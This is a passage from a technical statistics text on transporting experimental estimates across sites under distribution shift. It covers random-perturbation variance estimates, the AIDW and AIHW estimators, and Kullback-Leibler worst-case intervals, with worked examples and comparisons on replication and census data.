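Jin and Rothenhäusler apply four functions to each standardized covariate x: x itself, x², sin x and cos x. The x² function detects a change in spread, which t_X misses. For a bell-shaped covariate, the correlation between x and sin x is 0.92, and between x² and cos x it is −0.96, so the four provide about as much information as two separate functions. A covariate with only two values, such as treatment history recorded as yes or no, provides only one piece of information whatever function the analyst applies. Correlation among the functions makes δ̂² less precise but does not bias the moment equation.

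The precision depends mainly on the number of distinct functions, and enrolling more people does not make up for having too few. The same limit applies when Zhang and Rothenhäusler use δ² to adapt prediction models to a population known only through subgroup averages. Their confidence intervals are asymptotically valid only if the number of those averages grows.

### From δ² to a 95% interval

If we ignore the extra noise from weighting, the difference between θ̂_w and the target's own estimate has variance s²·(v + κδ²), where v = 1/n_P + 1/n_Q. For κ = 1, the 95% interval is

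θ̂_w ± 1.96·s·√(v + δ̂²).

With s = 2.0, the half-width is 1.96 × 2.0 × √0.075 = 1.07, and the interval runs from −0.67 to 1.47. In the simple case, v + δ̂² equals t_X², so this is the constant-bound interval widened by a factor of 1.96.

The two also differ when t_X is very small. In the earlier case with t_X = 0.05, the moment equation would give δ̂² = 0. The normal interval would still include sampling error, so its half-width would be 0.55, compared with 0.10 for the constant bound.

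The multiplier 1.96 is correct only if the analyst knows δ². When δ² is estimated from four covariates with the simple formula, the estimate is so noisy that an interval using 1.96 would cover about 89% of the time. Student's t distribution accounts for this noise, and its 97.5% quantile with four degrees of freedom, 2.78, replaces 1.96. The table compares the multipliers for the worked example.

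| Basis | Multiplier of t_X·s | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bound | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 times the normal quantile | 1.47 | 0.81 |
| Normal quantile, κ = 1 | 1.96 | 1.07 |
| Student's t with four covariates, κ = 1 | 2.78 | 1.52 |

For treatment effects, κ = 1 is usually too cautious. Nobody can measure κ directly, because it depends on individual gains. Jin and Rothenhäusler avoid this problem by estimating the mean outcome separately for treated and untreated people, then subtracting. If the analyst adds the two variances, as for independent estimates, then with 50 people in each group at each site and outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, each group contributes 1/50 + 1/50 + 0.055 = 0.095. The half-width is 1.96 × √0.19 = 0.85, the same as κ = 0.5 would give. This interval is still too wide if people who score well with the programme also tend to score well without it, because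 the shifts in the two groups then partly cancel.

### Pooling the samples instead of weighting people

Random perturbation also affects which estimate to use at the centre of the interval. Reweighting is meant to reproduce every covariate difference between the two samples. If some of those differences are random, the weights add noise without correcting for the changes that the same random process caused in the outcome.

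Jin and Rothenhäusler therefore propose augmented inverse distance weighting (AIDW), which gives every source person the same weight. For a mean outcome, where φ = Y, the estimate is

(1/n_P) Σ {Y_i − φ̂_P(X_i)} + α·(1/n_P) Σ φ̂_P(X_i) + (1 − α)·(1/n_Q) Σ φ̂_P(X′_j).

The first sum corrects for the regression's average error in the source. The other two blend the regression's average predictions for the source and the target. At α = 1, the estimate is the plain source mean. At α = 0, it relies entirely on the target's covariates.

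As an estimate of θ_Q, AIDW has approximate variance

(1/n_P + δ²)·s² + {α²·(1/n_P + δ²) + (1 − α)²/n_Q}·Var_P(φ_P(X)).

The part with s² does not depend on α, because no use of the covariates can remove variation that they do not predict. In the braces, relying on the source average brings in both sampling error and perturbation, while relying on the target average brings in only the target's sampling error. The variance is smallest at

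α* = (1/n_Q) / (1/n_P + 1/n_Q + δ²).

With 400 students in each state and δ² = 0.07, α* is 0.033. The estimate of the average gain in the school example is then 0.033 × 5.2 + 0.967 × 7.6 = 7.5 points. If δ² were zero, α* would be one half and the estimate would be 6.4 points, because the grades in the two samples would be equally good measurements of the same population.

AIDW is unbiased only on average over all the versions of New York that random perturbation could have produced, and it is biased for any particular one. AIDW also loses the protection that double robustness gives against a real change in the covariates. In the earlier example where the regression underestimates lower-grade students' gain by 2 points, reweighting the errors restores the estimate to 7.6. With equal weights and α = 0, the correction is only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which gives an estimate of 6.2 + 0.8 = 7.0.

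The benefit of equal weights is clearer under purely random perturbation. Jin and Rothenhäusler compare AIDW with weights that exactly balance the covariates, using a linear and correct outcome model, which favours balancing. Balancing still has the larger variance, and part of the excess is (s²/n_P)·(E[w²] − 1). With 100 people in the source and the school example's E[w²] of 1.375, this adds 0.015 to a variance of at least 0.26. More uneven weights would make the difference much larger.

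### Reweighting only the systematic part

AIDW does poorly when some covariates have changed for a systematic reason. Suppose the worked example had a fifth uncorrelated covariate, age, with a standardized difference of 1.0 because New York offers the programme only to older students. The average of the five squared differences would be 0.26. AIDW would treat the whole change as random perturbation and estimate δ² as 0.24, which nearly doubles the half-width for κ = 1, from 1.07 to 2.00.

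Augmented inverse hybrid weighting (AIHW) allows for both kinds of change. In its model, a systematic shift changes the distribution of a subset of the covariates, X_D, and random perturbation then acts on the resulting population. The weights ŵ_D correct only for the systematic shift. The estimate is

(1/n_P) Σ ŵ_D(X_i)·{Y_i − m̂(X_i)} + (1/n_Q) Σ m̂(X′_j).

The regression m̂ combines two predictions of the outcome, one from all the covariates and one from X_D alone. With λ for the weight on the prediction from all the covariates,

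λ = (w_D/n_P + δ²) / (w_D/n_P + δ² + 1/n_Q).

If the target sample is small, its averages are noisy and λ is low, so the estimate makes little use of the covariates outside X_D. If δ² is large, λ is close to 1. When no covariate has shifted systematically, w_D is 1 for everyone and AIHW reduces to AIDW with the best α.

In the example, the analyst would reweight on age and estimate δ² from the other four covariates, which again gives 0.055. If age is bell-shaped and its mean moves by one standard deviation, E[w²] is about 2.72, so weighting reduces the information from 100 Californians to that from about 37. The half-width is then about 1.19, compared with 2.00 for AIDW.

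To estimate ŵ_D, Jin and Rothenhäusler first fit weights to all the covariates, then regress the logarithm of those weights on X_D. This averages out much of the random variation, which a flexible model of the density ratio would otherwise reproduce.

The model has no systematic conditional shift, so AIHW could not correct for a change such as a shorter programme in New York.

### Finding the systematic covariates

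Sometimes researchers know which covariates belong in X_D because they set the recruitment rules. Otherwise, they can look for differences too large for random perturbation to explain. In the theory, a systematic difference keeps its size as the samples grow and the cells become finer, while random differences shrink towards zero.

For each covariate outside X_D, the diagnostic removes the part that X_D predicts, reweights the source, and compares the averages of what remains in the two samples. It divides each difference by the standard deviation expected from sampling and perturbation together. If the largest ratio exceeds the warning threshold given earlier, X_D probably omits something systematic. The analyst can add that covariate to X_D and repeat the test until no ratio exceeds the threshold.

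This test can miss large shifts because they also raise δ̂². Suppose an analyst starts with X_D empty and estimates δ² from the mean differences of five covariates. The largest standardized result cannot exceed √5 ≈ 2.24, even if one covariate has changed enormously and the others not at all. The threshold for five covariates is 2.58, so the test could never give a warning. Using x² and the other functions to estimate δ² weakens this effect but does not always remove it.

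Jin and Rothenhäusler use two simpler selection rules in their data analyses. The first selects each covariate whose difference is significant after allowing for δ̂². If none is significant, it selects the three covariates with the largest differences, so it always treats some differences as systematic. The second fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the standardized differences and selects the covariates in the group with the larger ones. They describe these tools as heuristic, since their theorems assume that the analyst fixed X_D in advance.

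In simulations with 1,000 people per sample, choosing X_D automatically gave almost the same errors as knowing the correct set. AIHW's intervals became somewhat too wide when the systematic shift was large. AIDW's became much too wide, for the same reason as in the age example.

### Results on three datasets

Jin and Rothenhäusler tested the methods on pairs of sites from the Pipeline project, the deliberately varied panels and US census data. They compared AIDW and AIHW with the usual doubly robust estimator and with stable balancing weights.

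In the Pipeline data, AIDW and AIHW had reliable interval coverage and smaller errors than both weighting methods. For one hypothesis, AIDW's root mean squared error was up to 40% lower than that of the doubly robust estimator. AIHW performed about as well as AIDW, though AIDW was sometimes slightly more accurate.

An improvement this large is probably due more to unstable weights than to the pooling formula. With a plain mean and an accurate regression, the value of α that best predicts the target's reported estimate is zero, because the same participants supply the target's covariates and its hidden outcomes. Pooling can help only by reducing the effect of errors in the fitted regression, and most of the gain has to come from dropping the individual weights. A 40% lower error means a 64% lower mean squared error. For uneven weights alone to explain that at two sites of equal size, E[w²]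 would have to be at least 4.6, the level at which 100 participants provide as much information as about 22 equally weighted ones. Weights that uneven are possible in small samples with several covariates.

On the deliberately varied panels, the AIDW and AIHW intervals had at least 95% coverage for every target panel. AIHW usually had the smallest errors, especially with the mixture rule, but AIDW's were only slightly larger. The doubly robust intervals often fell short of 95% coverage, while those from stable balancing weights came close to it even though they make no allowance for conditional shift. This suggests that the conditional shifts between panels were small, which is consistent with the low shift ratios, and that noisy weights caused many of the doubly robust estimator's misses.

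The census data are the hardest test. Each site is a state, and the quantity of interest is the share of people who earn more than $50,000. AIDW and AIHW consistently had smaller errors than the weighting methods. The improvements were especially large for Missouri, North Carolina and Tennessee, and were also large for pairs of states whose covariate averages differed most. But their intervals missed the true value too often for states such as California, New York and Tennessee.

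Some unevenness between states would occur even if the model were correct. All the intervals for California predict the same estimate, so if that estimate is unusual, many of them miss it together. But wages and living costs also differ persistently between states, so people of the same age and education may be more likely to have incomes above $50,000 in California than elsewhere. Such a difference would be a systematic conditional shift, which AIHW cannot represent.

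### Allowing outcomes to shift more than covariates

If outcomes shifted more than covariates in the census data, as Jin and Rothenhäusler suspect, the estimate of δ² was too small for the outcome. Their proposed sensitivity analysis inflates it. With g for the inflation factor and κ = 1, the half-width becomes

1.96·s·√(v + g·δ̂²).

In the worked example, it grows from 1.07 at g = 1 to 1.41 at g = 2 and 1.92 at g = 4. The choice of g matters most in large samples like the census data, where v is close to zero. If g were really 2 and the analyst used 1, a nominal 95% interval would cover about 83% of the time. If g were really 4, coverage would be about 67%.

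The covariates contain no information about g. An analyst with outcomes from other states could choose the smallest g that gives 95% coverage among those states, but this again assumes that the new state behaves like the earlier ones. Without such outcomes, the analyst can report how large g must be before the conclusion changes. If the estimate in the worked example were 1.20 instead of 0.40, the interval would exclude zero at g = 1 but include it once g exceeded about 1.3. The sign of the effect would therefore be in doubt if outcomes shifted even modestly more than covariates.

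## The worst-case interval under a Kullback-Leibler limit

The constant bound and the estimates of δ² both use the visible shift to gauge the unseen one. A worst-case interval does not require a link between the two shifts. The analyst chooses a limit on how far New York's true distribution may be from the reweighted source, then finds the lowest and highest averages of φ among all distributions within that limit. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler built such an interval to compare with the constant bound, using Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure the distance.

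### KL divergence and its direction

If q_k and p_k are the shares of category k in two populations, the KL divergence of Q from P is

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ q_k·log(q_k/p_k),

with natural logarithms. For continuous data, an integral over densities replaces the sum. The divergence is zero when the two populations have identical shares and positive otherwise.

The reweighted source, P_w, combines the target's covariates with the source's responses. In the school example, it has New York's mix of grades and California's tutoring rates. Half of its lower-grade students therefore lack a tutor, compared with 30% in New York A. The divergence within this group is

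0.3·log(0.3/0.5) + 0.7·log(0.7/0.5) = −0.1532 + 0.2355 = 0.0823.

Tutoring among higher-grade students is the same in both populations, so they add nothing to the divergence. Lower-grade students make up 70% of New York, so the divergence for the whole population is 0.7 × 0.0823 = 0.058. For New York B, the divergence is 0.027.

Swapping the two populations in the KL divergence changes the result. The 2024 preprint by Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler uses KL(P_w ‖ Q) in the main text and KL(Q ‖ P_w) in the appendix. Only the order in the appendix leads to the exponential formula derived below.

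The direction of the divergence matters most when one population lacks a group that the other has. If KL(Q ‖ P_w) is at most 0.1, New York may lack groups that make up as much as 9.5% of the reweighted source, because removing a share ε produces a divergence of log(1/(1−ε)). But New York cannot contain a group that the source lacks, because the divergence would then be infinite. If instead KL(P_w ‖ Q) is at most 0.1, New York must contain every group in the reweighted source, but up to 9.5% of its students could belong to new groups. Those students could have any outcomes, so the worst case would be infinite for an outcome with no maximum.

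### Solving the worst-case problem

Let ρ be the KL radius. The upper end of the interval is the largest value of E_Q′[φ] among all distributions Q′ with KL(Q′ ‖ P_w) ≤ ρ. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reduce this search over distributions to a search for one number. They work with the likelihood ratio L, the factor by which Q′ makes each kind of record more or less common than it is in P_w. With E_w for an average over P_w, the problem is to

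maximize E_w[φL] subject to E_w[L·log L] ≤ ρ and E_w[L] = 1.

The next step is to put a price λ > 0 on divergence and maximize

E_w[φL] − λ·(E_w[L·log L] − ρ).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to L is zero for every record, so φ − λ(log L + 1) + c = 0, where the constant c makes L average to 1. Solving for L gives

L = exp(φ/λ) / E_w[exp(φ/λ)].

This is exponential tilting. Records with high φ become more common and records with low φ become rarer, and a smaller λ means a stronger tilt. When we substitute L back into the expression, the terms containing E_w[φL] cancel, and the upper end of the interval is

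θ_upper = min over λ > 0 of {λ·log E_w[exp(φ/λ)] + λρ}.

For the lower end, the analyst applies the same formula to −φ and reverses the sign of the answer.

Every value of λ gives a valid upper bound, not only the best one. The divergence between Q′ and the tilted distribution cannot be negative, and writing out that divergence gives

E_Q′[φ] ≤ λ·log E_w[exp(φ/λ)] + λ·KL(Q′ ‖ P_w).

The last term is at most λρ. An imprecise search for λ can therefore make the interval too wide but never too narrow.

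In practice, we estimate E_w with a weighted average over the source sample, and a computer finds λ almost instantly. Some problems also involve a decision, such as how many places to fund at each school. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) rewrites such problems as conic programs, a class of convex problems that standard software can solve.

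### The normal case

If φ is normal under P_w with mean θ_w and standard deviation σ_w, the expression to minimize becomes

θ_w + σ_w²/(2λ) + λρ.

Its minimum is at λ = σ_w/√(2ρ), and the interval is

θ_w ± σ_w·√(2ρ).

In the earlier worked example, the reweighted estimate is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 2.0. With ρ = 0.1, the half-width is 2.0 × √0.2 = 0.89 and the interval runs from −0.49 to 1.29. The constant bound gave a half-width of 0.55. The two half-widths would be equal if ρ were t_X²/2, or 0.0375.

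The table illustrates the scale of ρ. Its middle column shows how far the share of people with some characteristic could rise from 50% if nothing else changed.

| ρ | Largest share, starting from 50% | Half-width with σ_w = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 72% | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 2.00 |

The worst case can be an ordinary population. Hu and Hong show that tilting a normal distribution moves its mean and leaves its variance unchanged, as happens when everyone's φ changes by the same amount. Suppose New York's graders take five points off every score, the quantity of interest is the mean score, and the covariates predict none of the variation. With a standard deviation of 15, the divergence is (5/15)²/2 = 0.056. If the radius is set to exactly that divergence, the interval has a half-width of 15 × √0.111 = 5 points, so it just reaches the new mean.

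### What a correct radius guarantees

If KL(Q ‖ P_w) is at most ρ and the analyst knows P_w exactly, the interval is certain to contain θ_Q, whatever the cause or direction of the shift. Weaker tilts produce every value between θ_w and each endpoint, so every value in the interval equals θ_Q for some population Q within the limit, and the divergence limit alone does not justify a narrower interval.

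This protection makes the interval much wider than a typical shift requires when the shift has no particular direction. Jin and Rothenhäusler contrast limits of this kind, which restrict the size of a fixed but unknown density ratio, with their own model, in which part of that ratio is random. In their version of the earlier example with 100 cells and weights of 0.5 or 1.5, the cells divide people by covariates and outcome together. The KL divergence between the two populations is then about 0.13, and reweighting on a few covariates would remove little of it. A standardized mean typically moves by 0.05, but in the worst case for ρ = 0.13 it moves by about 0.51, ten times as far.

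The gap arises because the divergence adds up the changes in all the cells, while most of those changes cancel in the mean. With 400 cells and the same weights, the typical move would fall to 0.025, but the divergence and the worst case would stay the same. An analyst who believes the perturbation is random therefore gets a wider interval in order to cover a coordinated change that is very unlikely under that model.

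The divergence also depends on which variables the analyst includes. The figure of 0.058 for New York A includes the change in tutoring, which nobody recorded. If tutoring affects scores only for students in the programme, the divergence between the two populations' records of grades, treatment and scores is only about 0.01, because half the students are untreated and scores only weakly indicate who has a tutor. The smaller radius is sufficient because φ depends only on those records. With a standard deviation of 30 points, it gives a half-width of about 4 points instead of 10. The true conditional part is −2.8.

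### Holding the known distributions fixed

The worst-case problem in the preprint limits the divergence of the whole distribution, but it does not require Q′ to have the target's covariate distribution. Yet the analyst knows that distribution from the target's records. The divergence splits into two non-negative terms:

KL(Q′ ‖ P_w) = KL(Q′_X ‖ Q_X) + E_Q′[KL(Q′_φ|X ‖ P_φ|X)].

The covariate term is zero for the real target but generally positive for the worst-case distribution, because tilting by φ gives more weight to covariate profiles with a high average φ. In the school example with ρ = 0.1, λ is about 67. Lower-grade students gain 8 points more on average than higher-grade students, so the tilt multiplies the ratio of lower-grade to higher-grade students by about exp(8/67) = 1.13. This raises the share of lower-grade students to 72%, compared with 70% in New York's records.

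To rule this out, we can require L to average to 1 within each covariate profile. The same derivation then gives

θ_upper = min over λ > 0 of {λ·E_Q[log E_P[exp(φ/λ) | X]] + λρ}.

The average over covariates is now outside the logarithm. Since the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, the new bound is never wider than the old one.

For small ρ, the best λ is large, and log E[exp(φ/λ)] is approximately the mean of φ divided by λ, plus its variance divided by 2λ². In the original problem, that variance is σ_w², the full variance of φ in the reweighted source. In the new problem, it is the variance of φ within a covariate profile, averaged over the target's covariates. If we call this s_w², the half-widths are approximately

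σ_w·√(2ρ) in the original problem and s_w·√(2ρ) with the covariates fixed.

The two variances differ by the variance of φ_P(X), the part of φ that the covariates predict. If the covariates predict half the variance of an outcome, fixing their distribution makes the interval for its mean 29% narrower. For the gain in the school example, grades account for about 1.5% of the variance, and the interval narrows by less than 1%.

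In *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, Ai and Ren (2024) make the same separation for intervals that predict one person's outcome. They reweight for the covariates and apply the limit only to the outcome given the covariates. Their limit must hold for every covariate profile, which is a stronger assumption than a limit on the average. In New York B, the divergence in tutoring is 0.020 for lower-grade students and 0.044 for higher-grade students, so a limit for every profile would have to be at least 0.044, while a limit on the average could be as low as 0.027.

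The original problem also leaves out how the target trial would assign treatment, which the analyst of an experiment knows. This omission widens the interval most when the scores are uncentred, because treated students then have a much higher φ than untreated ones. With ρ = 0.1, the half-width is about 60 points without centring and 13 with it. Most of the difference arises because the worst case has about 72% of New York's students receiving the programme, which the trial's design rules out, while the analyst still computes φ as if half of them did.

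Requiring L to average to 1 within each combination of covariates and treatment solves this problem and can narrow the interval even when the scores are centred. If the covariates predict half the variance in test scores, the relevant standard deviation falls from 2.0 to 1.4, as it did for the constant bound with adjusted scores, and the half-width for ρ = 0.1 falls from 0.89 to 0.63. Here, however, the narrower interval is no more likely to miss the true value at the same ρ, because the real target satisfies the added requirement.

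### Computing the bound from a sample

The worst-case distribution can only reweight the values of φ observed in the sample, so the upper bound is highest when all the weight is on the largest value. With n equally weighted people and no ties, that value starts with weight 1/n, and moving all the weight to it gives a divergence of log n. Once ρ reaches log n, the upper bound equals the sample maximum and cannot rise further. This threshold is 4.6 for 100 people and 6.0 for 400.

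Hu and Hong show that, in general, the upper bound reaches the largest φ once ρ is at least log(1/m), where m is the probability of that value. Here m is the weight of the person with the largest φ, or the combined weight of everyone tied for it. With ties, the bound can reach the maximum at a much smaller ρ. For a yes-or-no outcome with 80% of people answering yes, the upper bound is 100% when ρ = log(1/0.8) = 0.22.

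When φ is continuous, a radius near log n suggests that the sample is too small to estimate the bound reliably. For example, if φ is normal, n = 100 and ρ = 4.6 (about log 100), the true bound is 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, but the largest observation is typically only about 2.5 above it. The computed interval is then too narrow for the chosen radius, and increasing the radius would not widen it.

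Heavy tails cause a related problem. Hu and Hong prove that the worst-case mean is infinite for every positive ρ if the upper tail of φ falls more slowly than exponentially. Moving a small share ε of the population to values near z raises the mean by about εz, while the divergence is roughly ε times the logarithm of the factor by which those values become more common. If incomes follow a power law, this logarithm grows much more slowly than z, so choosing a larger z and a smaller ε can raise the mean without limit while keeping the divergence below ρ.

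A bound computed from a sample of incomes is always finite, so the analyst may not notice the problem. One symptom is that the bound keeps rising as the sample grows. Test scores between 0 and 100 do not have this problem. For incomes or medical costs, the analyst needs a cap on φ or an additional restriction, such as a limit on the density ratio itself.

### Choosing the radius from outcome data

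Hu and Hong concede that there may be no practical guideline for choosing the radius. When outcomes take only finitely many values, methods from earlier research can be used to derive a radius from the sample size. But that radius covers the error in estimating one population from a sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows, even though a larger sample doesn't reduce the difference between California and New York.

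Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler instead estimated the divergence between actual sites. For each person in the target, the logarithm of the density ratio between Q and P_w is

log(dQ/dP) − log(dQ_X/dP_X).

The left-hand ratio compares complete records in the two populations, and the right-hand ratio compares only covariates. Each comes from a classifier that distinguishes the two sites, as in ordinary reweighting. Averaging the difference over the people in the target gives an estimate of KL(Q ‖ P_w). The 0.99 quantile of these estimates across the site pairs was used as ρ.

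The classifier for complete records requires outcomes from the target, which the interval is supposed to predict. The procedure is therefore suitable for a test on replication data but not for a new school. In such a test, it also gives the worst-case method an advantage over the constant bound, because the radius reflects the hidden outcomes and the constant bound does not use them.

A single radius for all pairs makes the interval too wide for most of them. Suppose the divergence is about 0.02 for a typical pair of sites, and the radius is set to the 0.99 quantile, which is 0.1. The half-width is proportional to √ρ, so the typical pair gets an interval about 2.2 times as wide as it would with its own divergence as the radius. The constant bound avoids this because t_X differs from pair to pair.

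### Errors in the radius and the estimate

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler caution that their worst-case bounds ignore estimation error. Some of this error comes from estimating the radius. Suppose two sites with 170 people each have identical populations, and the classifier for complete records uses the same covariates as the covariate classifier plus one roughly normal feature of the outcome, φ. If the analyst evaluates the classifiers on the people used to fit them, the estimated divergence is about half the squared standardized difference in φ between the sites. By chance alone, this estimate averages 0.006, and its 0.99 quantile is 0.039. Each further feature of the outcome that the classifier can use adds roughly another 0.006 to the average.

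Evaluating a classifier on people it was not trained on removes this upward bias but tends to make the estimated divergence too small, because the classifier can miss real differences between the sites. The estimate of KL(Q ‖ P_w) is also a difference between two uncertain quantities, so it can be negative although the true value cannot.

Errors in the covariate weights change the distribution at the centre of the worst-case problem. Ai and Ren prove that the guaranteed coverage of their intervals falls in proportion to the average absolute error in the weights. A larger ρ does not reliably compensate for this error, because ρ limits the distance from the true reweighted source distribution, not from a badly estimated one.

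Like the constant-bound formula, this one has no term for sampling error, so the interval would be a single point if ρ were zero. A simple correction adds the usual margin for sampling error to each end. With 100 people per site, σ_w = 2.0 and ρ = 0.1, the half-width becomes 0.894 + 0.554, or about 1.45. If the weights are nearly even and the variance is similar in the target, this interval contains the trial's estimate at least about 95% of the time for any shift within the limit.

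The upward error in the radius can partly hide this omission. In the example with identical populations and 170 people per site, ρ = 0.039 gives a half-width of 0.28 standard deviations, or 2.58 standard errors, which is the usual margin for a 99% interval. High coverage in a test could therefore come from sampling noise that inflated ρ. An analyst who used the same radius for a much smaller trial would lose some of that accidental protection.

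### When the target has no outcomes

The target's covariates do not determine ρ, because New York A and New York B have the same student records but different divergences from the reweighted source.

With outcomes from earlier trials at several sites, the analyst can estimate the divergence for each pair of sites and use a high quantile of these estimates as the radius for the new task. This requires the size of the unseen shift to be similar in the earlier trials and the new one. Calibrating the shift ratio r instead requires the unseen shift to grow in proportion to the visible one. A fixed radius might be better if all the sites recruited to the same quotas, because the quotas make t_X uninformative.

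Without earlier trials, an analyst could assume that the conditional divergence is no larger than the covariate divergence. This resembles the constant bound but can give a much wider interval, because KL divergence adds the shifts in independent covariates while t_X averages them. For the four covariates in the worked example, if they are normal and only their means differ, the divergence is (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.15. The half-width is 2.0 × √0.30 = 1.10, twice that of the constant bound. With sixteen covariates and the same t_X, it would be four times that of the constant bound. The assumption is also no easier to check than the one behind the constant bound.

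The remaining option is a sensitivity analysis, which reports how large ρ must be before the conclusion changes. For a normal φ, the interval reaches zero when

ρ = (θ̂_w/σ_w)²/2.

With an estimate of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 2.0, this divergence is 0.02, about the same as when the share of people with some characteristic rises from 50% to 60%. With an estimate of 1.20, it is 0.18, which matches a rise from 50% to about 79%. These comparisons describe only the size of the shift. A change in one characteristic usually moves the average of φ by less than the worst case does, so the divergence between real schools could exceed 0.02 without reversing the sign of the effect.

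## Coverage and width of the two approaches on the same data

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler tested the constant bound and the worst-case interval on the same pairs of sites. In both the Pipeline project and Many Labs 1, the constant-bound intervals had high coverage and were shorter on average than the worst-case intervals. Part of that advantage comes from the set-up, because the worst-case interval used such a cautious radius that it would have been longer even if all the sites had been identical.

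### The tests

They ran one comparison with auxiliary data (outcomes from earlier studies at several sites) and one without. Without these data, the constant bound used only the source data and the target's covariates. The alternatives were the no-shift interval, the worst-case interval and an oracle, which uses information no analyst would have in practice. For each hypothesis, they computed the average interval length and the share of site pairs whose interval contained the target's estimate.

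The no-shift intervals often fell short of 95% coverage. The constant-bound intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses and were shorter than the worst-case intervals.

With auxiliary data, quantiles of the ratios from other hypotheses replaced the limits of −1 and 1. Coverage was close to 95%, and the intervals were much shorter than the worst-case ones. This result is the more convincing of the two because the test hypotheses were not used to set the quantiles.

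Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler had already observed in these same two projects that most shift ratios lie between −1 and 1. The coverage of the constant bound is another way of stating that finding, so the comparison adds information only about interval length.

Their preprint charts the lengths, scaled so that the widest method for each hypothesis has length 1. This preserves the ratio between two methods' lengths but not the lengths themselves. In the worked example, the half-widths of 0.55 for the constant bound and 0.89 for a KL radius of 0.1 would appear as 0.61 and 1. Half-widths of 5.5 and 8.9 would look the same on the chart, although both intervals would be too wide to help anyone decide whether to adopt the programme.

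### Different levels of caution

In the test without auxiliary data, the worst-case radius was the 0.99 quantile described earlier. High coverage was almost guaranteed because that quantile depends on the hidden target outcomes. When auxiliary data are available, the radius can come from other hypotheses, which removes this advantage, but a 0.99 quantile is still conservative.

The constant bound has no confidence level at all. To see how much this affects the lengths, suppose every site had the same population and 170 participants. Suppose also that there were many covariates, that they predicted little of the outcome, and that the radius reflected only chance differences in φ. The intervals would then look like this:

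| Interval | Half-width, in units of s | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bound | 0.11 | 68% |
| No shift | 0.21 | 95% |
| Worst case, 0.99-quantile radius | 0.28 | 99% |

The constant bound is the shortest because it has the lowest coverage. If we rescaled all three bounds to 95% coverage, they would have the same length.

In the replication data, the constant bound did reach 95% coverage for most hypotheses, so the distortion there is smaller. With normal errors, a 99% interval is 31% longer than a 95% interval based on the same information. A worst-case interval a third longer than the constant-bound interval would therefore not be evidence against the worst-case method, but a larger difference would need another explanation.

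A fairer test would use some of the hypotheses to set the multiplier of t_X·s and the KL radius so that each approach has 95% coverage. It would then compare the interval lengths on the remaining hypotheses.

### Fixed width or variable width

Even at equal coverage, the two intervals would vary differently in width from pair to pair. With a single radius, the worst-case interval has almost the same width for every pair if σ_w is similar at all the sites, while the width of the constant-bound interval varies with t_X.

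In the published article, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler conclude that shifts in observed covariates can predict shifts in unobserved variables. One could test this directly by comparing the constant bound with a fixed-width interval at the same coverage. If t_X carried no information about the unseen shift, varying the width with it would only add noise.

Suppose that within each pair, the standardized error (θ̂_Q − θ̂_w)/s and every standardized covariate difference have the same standard deviation τ, which may differ between pairs. The table gives the average half-width, in units of s, needed for 95% coverage across all the pairs. The intervals that follow t_X use the Student's t quantile as the multiplier. In the right-hand column, the analyst knows τ for each pair.

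| Values of τ | Fixed width | t_X from 4 covariates | t_X from 10 covariates | τ known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for all pairs | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 for half, 0.3 for half | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 for half, 0.35 for half | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

When all the pairs shift equally, a fixed width is best. With ten covariates, t_X gives shorter intervals once the shifts differ moderately between pairs. With four, the shifts must differ more before the benefit of using t_X outweighs its noise.

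Average length doesn't show how coverage varies with the strength of the shift. In the middle row, the fixed-width interval covers nearly 100% of the mildly shifted pairs but only 90% of the strongly shifted ones, while the intervals based on t_X cover 95% of each. This matters to a school in a state that differs a lot from California, because good average coverage across other pairs of states doesn't guarantee good coverage for its state.

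### Why a KL limit allows such large changes

A KL limit restricts how much the population changes, but not whether the changes all push the result the same way. To see this, divide the source into M cells of equal size. Let a_m be the average of φ in cell m, and let w_m be the cell's share of the target divided by its share of the source. Then

E_Q[φ] − E_P[φ] = (1/M) Σ (w_m − 1)(a_m − ā) = corr(w, a) · sd(w) · sd(a),

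where the correlation and standard deviations are across cells. This is exact. The result changes a lot only if the weights vary, the outcomes vary, and the cells that grow tend to be those with high φ or those with low φ.

The divergence depends only on the weights:

KL(Q ‖ P) = (1/M) Σ w_m·log w_m ≈ sd(w)²/2.

The approximation holds for small changes, because w·log w is then close to (w − 1) + (w − 1)²/2 and the deviations w_m − 1 average to zero. Swapping P and Q gives the same approximation, so the direction of the divergence hardly matters when the shift is small.

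A radius just large enough to contain the target is therefore about sd(w)²/2. The worst distribution within that radius has weights that vary just as much but correlate perfectly with φ, so it moves the result by about sd(w) standard deviations. If the weights are independent and random, their correlation with φ is zero on average and typically about 1/√M in either direction. The result then typically moves by sd(W)/√M standard deviations, where W is a random weight with mean 1.

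In the earlier example with 100 cells, sd(W) is 0.5 and the typical correlation is 0.1, so the worst case, about 0.5 standard deviations, was ten times the typical movement. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two approaches, since an interval should contain more than typical movements. A 95% interval for the random movement would extend 0.1 standard deviations on either side, so the worst-case interval is about five times as wide.

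The difference shrinks if many cells change together, as in the earlier example of a recession that moves the 100 cells in ten blocks. For an outcome that differs only between blocks, the typical correlation rises to about 0.32 and the typical movement to 0.16 standard deviations.

### How much of this appears in the tests

The √M argument assumes a radius large enough to contain the target's distribution. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler estimated their radius with classifiers. A classifier that uses only a few features of each record cannot detect independent changes in a hundred cells. It would miss most of the divergence, so the estimated radius would be too small and the worst-case interval narrower than the argument implies.

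Suppose the classifier for complete records differs from the covariate classifier only by adding φ. For small shifts, the estimated divergence for a pair is then about half the square of the scaled error (θ̂_Q − θ̂_w)/s. If this error is normal with the same standard deviation τ for every pair, the 0.99-quantile radius gives a half-width of 2.58·τ·s, regardless of the number of cells.

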